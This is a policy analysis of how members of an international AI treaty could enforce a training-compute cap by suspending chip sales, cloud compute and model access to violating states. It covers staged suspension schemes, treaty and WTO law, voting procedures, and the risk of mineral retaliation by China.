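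The rule covers such arrangements by requiring a chip seller to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. Holland & Knight explain that it also covers a customer from another country that trains a model for a Chinese company. If the data centre won't provide the information, the seller must assume that the sale needs a licence unless it can resolve the doubt. This makes it harder for a customer to hide behind a shell company, but an honest data centre may also be refused chips because a customer won't disclose its owners.

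Even an accurate monitoring system would mostly flag innocent customers, because serious breaches would be rare. Suppose providers handle 10,000 large jobs a year, and five of them break a training cap. If the system detects 90 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other jobs, it will flag four or five breaches and about 100 compliant jobs, so only about one alert in 23 will be genuine. A provider should therefore question the customer before suspending service, unless it has reason to think that a banned run is about to finish.

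Companies that fear penalties are likely to be less patient. After the November rule, Dell and Supermicro told customers in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia that they had stopped shipments on Nvidia's instructions, according to Sözcü's *Nvidia'dan kriz yaratacak hamle*. A cloud executive told the Financial Times that companies had no clear guidance on applying for a licence, though the 90 days were already running. A treaty would encourage such caution if it punished providers for missing a violator but not for cutting off the wrong customer, as with banks and grey-listed countries.

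Suspension also costs the country that hosts the data centre. The investment bank Natixis estimates that 32 percent of the data-centre capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026). The article also cites a calculation that a cluster of Nvidia's B200 chips funded mostly by debt must be rented out about 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs. A full data centre that lost 32 percent of its business would fall to 68 percent, below that 80 percent, until it found new tenants.

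Some lenders paused new deals with Chinese customers after the rule came out, according to The Business Times' *'Data centre financing may hit the brakes'*. Others had already asked for termination fees and larger upfront payments. Such terms would make a suspension easier for providers to bear, so a treaty might require them in contracts with any foreign government or large developer.

### Data centres beyond the members' reach

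Members can't suspend service from a data centre that the violator runs itself. Rented computing abroad makes up an estimated 23 percent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027, according to figures Natixis cites. If every foreign provider stopped serving China in 2026, China would keep 77 percent of its computing. The loss would equal about three and a half months of growth at the rate Epoch AI estimates for chip sales. It could hurt Chinese developers more than its size suggests, because the rented chips may be better than those available at home.

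A small country without large data centres might lose nearly all its computing power if its cloud access were suspended. Suspension is therefore likely to be most effective against the states least able to train a dangerous model.

The threat of suspension also gives governments a reason to build sovereign data centres, which they or their own companies control at home. A foreign company that still runs the software or holds the administrator's passwords can probably disrupt the service. If local staff run everything, the members can withhold only updates, repairs and new chips. A third country with a sovereign data centre may also rent the violator capacity to replace what members have withdrawn.

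### From hosted models to published ones

A model is easiest to withdraw when users reach it through a website or programming interface, because the developer can close their accounts. Developers already refuse customers by country. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from unsupported places, including China. Microsoft said at the time that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, so members of an agreement would also have to close off access through every company that resold a model. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever the owned companies operated. An agreement could use the same checks against a violator, although none of these restrictions was a response to a breach of an agreement.

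A suspended user keeps whatever the model has already produced for it, including software and research. It may also have enough answers to train a cheaper model to imitate the original, a method called distillation. Ending access stops the user from collecting more answers but doesn't affect a copy it has already trained.

A developer can also withdraw some functions and leave others running. OpenAI did something similar when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and that only a small group of testers was to have the full capabilities. The members of an agreement could move a violator's government and developers to the public version without any change for its schools and shops. But advanced cyber tools also help defenders find weaknesses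 in their own systems, so losing them might make it easier for thieves to steal the oversized model the violator had trained.

Some governments won't send sensitive data to a foreign company's servers, so a developer may place the model's parameters in the customer's own secure facility. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to run one of its models this way on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The developer can encrypt the parameters so that they work only with a regularly renewed key, and withhold the next key from a violator. Withholding a key is much less certain to work than closing an account, because the host controls the building and may extract the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

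The AI Diffusion Rule would also have required licences to send the parameters of some advanced closed models abroad, but the November rule removed that requirement, which leaves more of the decision to developers. An agreement that relied on withdrawing shared models would need to limit where members could place the parameters, because a model can no longer be withdrawn once an untrustworthy host has a working copy.

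A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the parameters. A licence can forbid certain uses but can't prevent them. Meta's licence for its Llama models barred military use, yet Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a chatbot called ChatBIT on one of them. The developer can decide not to publish its next model, but that keeps the model from every outside user, including those in states that comply with the agreement.

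### Open-weight substitutes

Open-weight models weaken the sanction even if every developer of closed models takes part. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models take about four months to match the scores of the best closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. A suspended state could therefore use a model about as good, by that measure, as the best closed model of four months earlier.

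The UK AI Security Institute estimates the lag as a range, and only for cyber tasks. Its estimate is more useful for valuing restricted cyber functions but less useful for judging what a translation service or a hospital would lose. Neither measure accounts for other things customers pay for, such as reliability, technical support and data protection.

Substitutes weaken the threat by reducing V, the yearly loss from exclusion. Suppose access to closed models is worth $25 billion a year to a state, and open-weight models could replace four-fifths of that value. Losing access would then cost the state $5 billion a year. With a 60 percent chance of detection and a 90 percent chance that exclusion follows, the state would expect to lose $2.7 billion by breaking the rules. That would not deter the member in the earlier example, which gains $10 billion from a breach.

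Members could make open-weight substitutes less useful over time by agreeing not to publish the weights of their most capable models. If all the leading developers stopped publishing weights today, the best open-weight model would be about 16 months behind the best closed model after a year, assuming that closed models kept advancing at the same pace. China would have to agree, since its companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. The agreement would also do considerable harm to complying states, because researchers and small companies everywhere use these models.

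Withdrawing closed models and cloud compute together is more effective than withdrawing either alone. A state that loses only its accounts with closed developers can run open-weight models on rented chips, and one that loses only its cloud contracts can still use closed models through the developers' interfaces. A state that loses both can run open-weight models only on its own chips.

### What could a treaty offer?

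A benefit-sharing treaty might guarantee each member a set amount of rented computing power and cheap access to closed models, and fund engineers to adapt those models to local languages and public services. These benefits suit outcasting because they must be supplied continuously, unlike a one-off grant or training course, which can't be withdrawn once it has been given.

Such a promise need not be very expensive. Guaranteeing access to 10,000 chips would cost about $175 million a year, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. That access could be very valuable to a country with no large data centre, but would mean little to China or the United States. Like the Montreal Protocol's fund, the offer would therefore help most with states that want the technology but cannot afford it.

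The most attractive offer could also be the most dangerous, because a member that linked all 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 289 days. Fuhrmann identified the same problem in civilian nuclear aid. Members could instead offer computing power only for running models, by limiting how many chips one customer may link together. The provider can do this through its own network settings, whereas limiting chips it had sold would require special hardware.

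Recipients have good reason to distrust a supplier that can cut off their service. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data, although it had paid for the service, and went to court in Delhi. Microsoft restored the service within days. India had not imposed those sanctions, so a government that remembers the case may expect to lose its AI services in a future dispute even if it keeps every promise.

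Heim and colleagues warn that oversight of cloud companies could affect American providers' ability to sell to foreign governments, and that a lasting international arrangement has to address those governments' concerns. A treaty could require 90 days' notice before a suspension, or give each recipient several suppliers in different countries. But these protections would also help violators. During a 90-day notice period, a customer with 10,000 linked chips could perform another 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is less than a third of a 10²⁶ run but more than thirty times MIRI's limit. Requiring no notice for large training jobs and a long notice period for everything else would be safer.

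Public services need the longest period because people may depend on them without having any say in their government's training runs. Even a brief, sudden loss of software can be serious. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries cancelled appointments and operations. A hospital that used a foreign model to read scans might have no trained staff ready to replace it. Members would also find it harder to agree on a suspension that harmed patients, so exempting hospitals could make the threat against the violator's developers more believable.

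### A suspension in stages

Suppose a state rents 20,000 chips from other treaty members. Developers use 12,000 for training, businesses use 6,000 to run models, and hospitals and other public services use 2,000. The treaty caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors find evidence that a developer in that state has completed a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with government support. The members could respond as follows.

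| Trigger | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of a breach | New contracts, and any job that links more than 128 chips | All smaller jobs and all hosted models |
| A ruling confirms the breach | Rental of the 12,000 training chips, and access to restricted model functions | Business and public services |
| No remedy 90 days after the ruling | Business services, after 60 days' notice | Public services at their earlier level |
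| Inspectors confirm that the state has complied | Nothing | Business services return first and training last |

The first step could take effect within hours and would be easy to reverse. At the speed assumed earlier, a group of 128 chips would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would have to pause lawful training runs, though they could save their progress and continue later. The limit should therefore expire after a month or so if no ruling follows.

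Hospitals and public services would keep their 2,000 chips throughout. Even if the government linked them all for training, they would need about four years to reach the cap. The exemption would be much riskier under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, which 2,000 linked chips could reach in about 15 days and a single group of 128 in under eight months. The provider would then have to let these customers run only approved models, because restricting the size of their jobs wouldn't be enough.

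The state could also benefit indirectly. If foreign chips continue to serve its hospitals, it can use more of its own for training, just as imported fuel could leave India more domestic uranium for weapons. Capping the exempt services at their earlier level would limit this benefit but not eliminate it. Ending the exemption would harm patients who had no part in the training run.

Restoring service would take longer than stopping it. The provider may have rented the chips to someone else, and businesses may have moved to open-weight models or to a provider outside the treaty. Members could reserve some of the withdrawn capacity for a fixed period, perhaps six months, so that a government willing to comply would know it could still get that capacity back.

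## Who may lawfully decide to exclude a state, and by what procedure?

Members that cut off a state's supply of chips or cloud services need a legal justification if they had promised to provide it. Against a member in breach, they can rely on the agreement's own suspension clause, the general law of treaties or the law of countermeasures. None of these works against a non-party, which has broken no promise. States are generally free not to trade with one another, but most have given up part of that freedom by joining the WTO.

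### Suspending a member

A suspension clause in the agreement itself is the safest basis. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which contains the general rules on treaties, lets members suspend a treaty towards one party whenever the treaty provides for it. (The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.)

Without such a clause, members have to use Article 60. It covers only a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A training run at three times the agreed cap would probably qualify, but a late report on a small data centre probably would not. The other parties may then suspend the treaty towards the violator by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach can act alone, and so can any party if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as when one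 state secretly rearms under a disarmament treaty. A training cap is similar, because each member holds back on the understanding that the others do too.

Members should suspend only the promised chip deliveries. Under Article 72, suspension releases both sides from their obligations to each other, so suspending the whole agreement would also free the violator from its duty to the other members to comply with the cap and admit inspectors.

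The default procedure is also too slow for AI. A state that wants to suspend must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If another party objects, the parties have 12 months to find a solution. A conciliation commission then has up to a year to report, and its report isn't binding. In those two years, 10,000 chips working at the speed assumed earlier could complete two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Waiting is also legally risky, because a state that knows of a breach and carries on as normal may lose its right to suspend.

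### Countermeasures and the states that may take them

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out limits on countermeasures, in which a state responds to another state's breach by breaking an obligation of its own. The injured state must first call on the violator to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may act at once if its rights are in urgent danger. Its countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and must end when the violator complies. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

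In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled against a state's response to a treaty breach because the response was disproportionate. Hungary had broken the treaty by abandoning its share of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the river's water for its own use. A pause in chip deliveries would be easy to reverse, but permanently disabling the violator's chips, which a MIRI paper lists as an option, would not be, so the violator would have to consent to it in the treaty itself.

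Lawyers disagree about whether a state that has suffered no particular injury may take countermeasures. The International Law Commission allows such a state to demand that the violator stop, but left open whether the state may break its own obligations to apply pressure. During the drafting, China and other governments objected that powerful states would abuse such a right. Supporters point out that the United States ended South African airlines' landing rights in 1986 over apartheid, and that Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, though Russia had attacked Ukraine and not them. But governments often took such steps without calling them countermeasures, which weakens the precedents.

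The dispute may not matter for a training cap. The Commission treats every party as injured when a breach radically changes the position of them all, so a chip exporter could respond even if a training run above the cap did it no particular harm. An AI agreement could remove the remaining doubt by stating that a breach of the cap injures every member.

### A chip ban on non-members

A treaty can't bind a non-member without its consent, so members can only restrict their own exporters. If the non-member and the exporting country both belong to the WTO, the WTO agreements still govern trade between them.

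Members may put economic pressure on outsiders to join, but Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. A state that joined MIRI's proposed agreement because it feared a missile strike might later argue that its consent was invalid. The article doesn't mention economic pressure, so a state that joined to regain its chip supply would find this much harder to argue.

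Banning chip exports to states outside an AI agreement seems to break two rules of the GATT, the trade agreement that is now part of WTO law. Under Article I, if a WTO member's export rules give one country's buyers an advantage, they must give buyers in all WTO members the same advantage. Article XI forbids export bans and restrictive export licences. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled against Japan partly because its semiconductor export licences took up to three months to issue.

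No panel has applied either article to export controls imposed for security reasons. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, calls the question of whether they apply surprisingly close. Governments have usually turned directly to the exceptions. In 1949 the other members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export licences by 17 votes to 1 on security grounds, without deciding whether the licences broke Article I. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022 and expanded it in January 2025, but it had not reached a panel when Jaffe wrote.

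### Health, safety and security exceptions

Article XX allows trade restrictions that are necessary to protect human life or health, provided that they don't discriminate unjustifiably between countries in the same situation. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that hadn't adopted US-style protection for sea turtles. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that recognised comparable foreign programmes. By the same reasoning, a chip ban would be easier to defend if it exempted non-members that observed the training cap and accepted inspection. Belfield's agreement has an advantage here because it would exclude states for their conduct, whereas Aguirre's would exclude any state that hadn't signed.

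*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (De Anzizu, 2023) argues that WTO rules permit trade restrictions on non-parties if those restrictions mirror the rules between parties. De Anzizu wrote it for an environmental law group that supports such restrictions. The WTO's guidance, which Jaffe quotes, is more cautious. Members must report trade restrictions they adopt under treaties such as the Montreal Protocol and name the WTO provision that justifies them.

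Someone must also check that a state qualifies for an exemption. Wildlife traders used countries outside CITES to make illegal goods look legal, so the parties now accept a non-party's permits only if that country has registered its authorities with the treaty's secretariat. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste lets its parties make separate agreements with non-parties on equivalent standards, but de Anzizu considers Basel weaker because its secretariat has no such control.

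WTO rulings suggest that objecting to another country's conduct doesn't always justify breaking trade rules. In January 2026 a panel ruled against American clean-energy tax credits that favoured domestic products, and rejected the argument that they protected public morals, according to South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026). The United States had argued that the credits protected Americans from China's unfair trade practices (ASIL's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*). In 2006 the Appellate Body ruled against a Mexican soft-drink tax that Mexico had defended as a way to make the United States obey a different trade agreement. A breach of an AI treaty might likewise not excuse breaking WTO rules, so members should agree in the treaty that the others may stop supplying any member that breaches it.

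Article XXI of the GATT, the security exception, lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances. These include trade in nuclear materials, which helps explain why nuclear suppliers have had little trouble with trade law. The article has no such provision for chips, so a government would have to show that a chip ban concerned goods supplied to a military establishment, or that the government acted in wartime or another emergency in international relations.

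Until 2019, no WTO panel had ruled on how far it could review a government's use of the security exception. That year, a panel upheld Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, but only after checking for itself that an emergency existed. In 2020, another panel found no plausible link between Saudi Arabia's security and its failure to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari television. In 2022, panels rejected the United States' security defence for its tariffs on steel and aluminium and for its rule that goods from Hong Kong carry a "China" label. In the Hong Kong case, the panel said an emergency required a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in international relations.

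Jaffe thinks the United States could best defend its chip controls under the clause on military supplies, since the Chinese military has reportedly obtained Nvidia chips. China replies that semiconductors mainly serve civilian purposes, as *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* explains. The clause would fit a global AI agreement less well, because members might want to exclude a country that had no military quarrel with any of them but refused to let inspectors into its data centres. Trade law may therefore protect an embargo on a rival better than it protects an impartial safety rule.

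A Security Council order would solve most of these problems, because Article XXI also covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. But the United States or China could veto an order against itself or a friendly state.

The United States wants to end all WTO review of the security exception. Under its March 2026 proposal, quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), panels would only note that a government had invoked the exception. In December 2024 the Biden administration had suggested letting an affected state seek "rebalancing" of trade concessions without challenging the security decision. Rebalancing could suit an AI agreement, because an excluded state might receive compensation without forcing members to resume dangerous sales.

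### Cloud services

The WTO's services agreement, GATS, would probably restrict a cloud suspension less than the GATT would. Its main duties protect foreign companies that sell services, not foreign customers who buy them, and it has no equivalent of the GATT Article XI ban on export restrictions. Refusing to rent chips to a non-member's developers may therefore break no rule. The non-member would have a better case if members shut the non-member's cloud companies out of their markets while admitting those of other WTO members. GATS has a security exception much like the GATT's. Jaffe notes that China's complaint also invokes GATS, but to challenge how the United States administers its limits on what Americans may do for Chinese chip firms.

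### The diamond waiver and the untested ozone rules

The Kimberley participants asked the WTO for permission instead of relying on an exception. In 2003, WTO members waived Articles I and XI so that a group of participants could ban diamond trade with outsiders. The decision cited legal certainty and left open whether the ban would have been lawful without the waiver. Members have since extended the waiver several times.

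A waiver for chips would be harder to get. It formally needs the support of three-quarters of the WTO's members, or 125 of the 166, but in practice members decide by consensus, so any country that expected to lose its chips could object. Taiwan, which MIRI's rules would treat as an outsider, belongs to the WTO and has already joined the consultations on China's chip complaint.

No government ever brought a GATT or WTO dispute over the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. A GATT lawyer had advised the negotiators that Article XX could cover the restrictions, and non-parties that complied could get an exemption. Most states that might have complained soon joined. By 2014 every party had ratified the first four amendments, according to the WTO, so no state was left to exclude. The lack of a dispute therefore doesn't show that the restrictions were lawful. The Kigali Amendment's trade ban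 could bring the first test in 2033 if some WTO members still haven't ratified the amendment.

### Winning a case without a remedy

Even a non-member with a strong legal case might not get its chips back. A respondent can refuse the first request for a panel, as the United States did on 24 November 2026 when Brazil challenged its tariffs (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil*, 2026). This only delays the panel, because members set it up at the second request unless they all object. Russia got a panel on the EU's carbon border charge this way in September (TPM Consultants, *October 2026*, 2026). That case may show how much room WTO law leaves for trade measures with an environmental purpose.

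The bigger obstacle is that a losing state can still appeal the ruling to the paralysed Appellate Body. Governments have done so 25 times, including four in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States appealed the tax-credit ruling this way, over China's protest (*Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*). In September, the United States blocked new appointments to the body for the hundredth time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). Some governments have agreed to use arbitration for their appeals instead, but the United States, the exporter that matters most for chips, has not.

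### Five ways to decide

The decision procedure matters as much as the legal basis. Suppose inspectors report 10,000 undeclared chips in a member state. Its government denies breaking the rules and says officials forgot to register a weather-forecasting centre. The state and a close ally both sit on the agreement's 15-member council.

| Procedure | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The accused state blocks exclusion | Every member can protect itself |
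| Consensus without the accused | The ally blocks exclusion | Two friendly states can protect each other |
| Two-thirds of the other 14 council members | Exclusion needs ten votes, so the ally must find four more opponents | States with no chips to sell can outvote those that bear the cost |
| Inspectors' finding takes effect automatically | Deliveries stop unless a council majority votes to resume them | A mistake does harm before anyone corrects it |
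| Each supplier decides | Some suppliers may stop while others continue | Rivalry or profit can influence the decision |

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe suspended Yugoslavia in 1992 under a rule that let the other members act by consensus without the accused state's agreement. The same rule would have been of little use against Russia in 2022, because Belarus could have blocked a suspension. Article 60 has the same weakness because it requires all the other parties to agree.

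Syria's suspension under the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a qualified majority can overcome opposition from the accused state's ally. In April 2020 investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons three times in March 2017, which Syria denied. The treaty's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities, even though Syria's ally Russia sat on the council. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference of all members suspended its voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions.

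That took a year from the investigators' report, even though the penalty cost the other members nothing. Chip exporters would lose sales by excluding a state, so they might refuse to carry out a decision imposed by others. An AI agreement could require a majority of the exporting members as well as two-thirds of the council. Similarly, a vote by the Montreal parties to tighten their controls needs majorities among both developed and developing countries. But a few large exporters could then block the exclusion of a friendly state.

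Automatic suspension works best when it is brief and depends on a simple fact. Inspectors can more easily establish that a building contains unregistered chips than prove what those chips computed. The Chemical Weapons Convention already favors speed in this way by letting a surprise inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours. In the example, the ally would need eight of the 15 votes to restart deliveries. Governments would probably fight hard over who appointed the inspectors.

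The best arrangement for this case would combine these procedures. The inspectors' finding would pause deliveries, and the council would need a two-thirds vote to suspend them for longer. Individual suppliers could hold a suspicious shipment for a few days but would have to report it, so that they couldn't quietly impose their own embargo.

### From accusation to return

A usable clause needs more than one standard of proof. Reasonable grounds, the standard the investigators used for Syria, would be enough for a pause, since members can quickly reverse one. A longer suspension should require clear and convincing evidence and a ruling by independent arbitrators, none of them from the accused state, its ally or a competing chip exporter. Refusing inspectors access should count as a separate breach, because a refusal is much easier to prove than what was inside the site.

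In the example, the accused state might have 72 hours to let inspectors return. If it refused, or if the inspectors confirmed that the chips were undeclared, new deliveries would stop. The arbitrators would have 60 days to rule, and the council would have another 14 to vote. The pause in deliveries would end after 90 days if the council hadn't approved a suspension. This timetable is fast enough to enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on a cluster of this size, but far too slow for MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, which would require inspectors to monitor the site from the start.

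The penalties could then increase in steps, starting with delays to the state's new chips and ending with the loss of its vote. Safety warnings would be exempt, as would public services, which are also exempt in the staged cloud suspension. The state would still have to meet its duties, including giving inspectors access. If the arbitrators rejected the accusation, the state should receive its delayed chips first, along with compensation for the delay.

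The council should fix the conditions for return when it imposes the suspension, so that members can't add new demands later. The state might have to register the chips, hand over the cluster's records and accept permanent monitoring of the site. Members shouldn't demand proof that the state has deleted an illegally trained model, because nobody can prove that no copy remains. They could instead require the state to disclose the model for testing and accept extra inspections for two years.

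Once inspectors certify that the state has met the conditions, supply should resume automatically unless two-thirds of the council votes to continue the suspension. If resuming supply required a new vote, a rival could keep the state excluded for reasons unrelated to the breach, and the state would have less reason to comply. Suspension is also safer than expulsion, because an expelled state must reapply and may face the kind of veto that has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A non-member should be able to qualify for supply by passing the same inspections, without any member's political approval.

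## Can exclusion work against a state the others depend on?

Excluding a state, even lawfully, also harms the states that exclude it, and some violators can make that harm much worse. Suppose Malaysia, China and the United States all belonged to an agreement with a training cap, and one of them exceeded the cap.

Malaysia imports its AI chips, so the United States and Taiwan could stop most new deliveries and would lose only a modest amount of business. When Washington began requiring licences for these chips in November 2026, Malaysia's second finance minister said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that Malaysia's growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in a worst case where data centres suffered six months of disruption and a quarter of the capacity under construction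 was late. Investors were more alarmed, and shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the data-centre boom fell nearly 20 percent in a day (IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*). HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore's prime minister offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips.

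The two countries' reactions suggest that an importer will accept a good deal of oversight to keep its supply, although neither had broken an AI agreement and the American rule was about Chinese customers. The Netherlands would be harder to threaten. It also buys its AI chips abroad, but the other members couldn't expand their own chip production for long without ASML's machines.

China already does without the best American chips and Dutch lithography machines, so the other members have less left to withhold. It can also retaliate by restricting mineral exports. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Gallium is used in semiconductors and military equipment.

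The United States depends on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands more than its lead in AI suggests. But Taiwan would lose its largest market if it refused to supply American companies, and it relies on American weapons for its defence. The United States could also stop ASML's production, because the company makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. An embargo also wouldn't affect the chips already in American data centres. At the speed assumed earlier, a developer with a million of them could reach even Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. Antigua could not enforce the WTO case it won, which involved a much smaller dispute.

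| Violator | What others could withhold | Main cost to them | What the violator could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | New chips, cloud compute, closed models | Some lost sales | Sites for data centres |
| China | Chips, memory, chip-making machines, rented compute | Lost sales and retaliation | Gallium, rare earths, graphite, access to its market |
| United States | Chip fabrication, memory, lithography machines, minerals | Loss of their largest customer, and perhaps of military protection | Chip designs, design software, cloud compute, closed models |

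The threat of retaliation lowers q, the chance that exclusion follows detection. Suppose the members value enforcing the cap at $10 billion a year, and an embargo would cost them $4 billion in chip sales. They would impose the embargo. If the violator could then cut off minerals and cost them another $12 billion, they would probably back down. A reserve that covered two-thirds of the missing minerals would reduce the total cost from $16 billion to $8 billion, making the embargo worthwhile again. Stockpiling gallium might therefore deter a breach better than a harsher embargo would, and gallium doesn't become obsolete in storage as chips do.

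### Minerals against chips

China has already restricted mineral exports in disputes with the United States, although neither side was enforcing an AI agreement. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. In April 2025, during a dispute over President Trump's tariffs, it imposed export controls on seven rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it was short of these magnets. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China that month, then lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal on rare earths.

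China expanded its rare-earth controls in October 2025, and Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of the month. China would pause the new controls for a year, and the United States would roll back a recent expansion of its restrictions on Chinese companies, halve one tariff to 10 percent and drop a threatened 100 percent tariff, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025).

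The two sides left some terms unclear. The White House said China would issue general licences that in effect removed the April controls too, but Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) reported that those controls stayed in place. A year later, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, said China still required licences and banned exports for American military use (Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)).

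The order of events suggests that the mineral controls helped push Washington into the truce, though the tariffs were also hurting American businesses and farmers. The controls did not give China a veto over American chip policy. The United States issued its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres while the truce was in force. China called the rule economic coercion and a violation of what the two presidents had agreed, but eight days later it extended the pause on its mineral ban to 27 January 2027.

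Both governments are keeping their threats in reserve. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that China was waiting to see how the United States enforced the rule. Another Chinese scholar said that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch". On 25 November the United States announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and most of the truce expires on 10 January.

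A state can use this kind of leverage against a lawful penalty as easily as against an unfair tariff. An AI agreement could forbid retaliation against an authorised exclusion, but a government that had already broken the training cap might break that rule too. The leverage weakens as the other side finds substitutes. The United States has signed rare-earth agreements with Australia and several Asian countries, though Semafor notes that the new supplies will take years to arrive. China is trying to replace American chips.

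### Are chips a good bargaining chip?

Chatham House argues that chip export controls are not enough, because smuggling and more efficient training weaken them and because countries also gain from spreading AI through their economies, which doesn't always require the largest model or the best chips. It also criticises Washington for changing its policy so often that even its allies can't plan around it. It recommends combining limits on training compute with controls on who can use advanced models and checks on cloud customers.

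These arguments are mainly about whether chip controls can slow China down, not whether China would make concessions to have them lifted. A control that smugglers partly evade still raises costs, so a government may bargain to have it removed. The article accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. The inconsistency it describes would damage a bargain most, because China has little reason to make concessions for a supply of chips that the next administration or Congress might end.

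The main argument that the supplier has real leverage is Belfield's point that old chips soon become uncompetitive, so the supplier has something to offer every year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented and smuggled chips would together provide about 40 percent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Losing both would set China back six to seven months at the growth rate assumed earlier for leading clusters.

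China's own decisions about Nvidia's H200 chips support both sides. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that in July 2026 China planned to let leading AI companies buy some of them, partly to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". The companies had to say how many they wanted and why, and the total might be less than 200,000 (*China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, The Straits Times, 2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China (*Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, Financial Express, 2026). An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so Epoch AI's median estimates imply that the chips in Hong Kong equalled roughly a third of China's total computing power at the end of 2025.

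Chinese developers evidently want American chips, but their government would rather protect its own chip industry than let them buy freely. An offer of chips might persuade the government to accept small obligations, such as reporting large training runs. But it seems unlikely to give up a model it considers vital to its security in exchange for chips it has been keeping out.

### With China or without it

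Belfield expects his agreement to begin among American allies, because rivalry, China's objections to the chip controls and fear of espionage would make it hard to include China. The allies could agree on terms more easily, and together they control the most advanced part of the supply chain. But their main target would be China, which has its own chip industry and could sell Huawei chips to any smaller state the allies excluded.

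China could also pressure the coalition's weaker members. Okun and Viterale write in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that China retaliated against South Korean companies after their government accepted American missile defences, and against Japanese companies after their prime minister spoke about Taiwan. Belfield counts both countries among the five states his agreement needs. China's Commerce Ministry warned in May 2025 that companies which applied American restrictions on Huawei's chips might be breaking Chinese law. A treaty embargo could likewise leave a company unable to obey one government without violating another's rules.

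A coalition led by the United States and China would solve the problem of rival suppliers. Scher and colleagues think it could attract nearly every other state, and an excluded importer would have almost nowhere else to buy advanced chips. But the coalition would have little power over the United States and China themselves. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, either country could veto surprise inspections of its own data centres and findings against itself.

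The two leaders could still threaten each other with chip and mineral embargoes outside the treaty, though each could make the same threats in any other dispute. Scher and Thiergart doubt that shared export controls would hold if a member later chose to break the agreement. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands might strengthen the controls by promising to stop supplying whichever leader exceeded the cap. China would probably not believe that they would cut off the United States, since all four depend on American military support.

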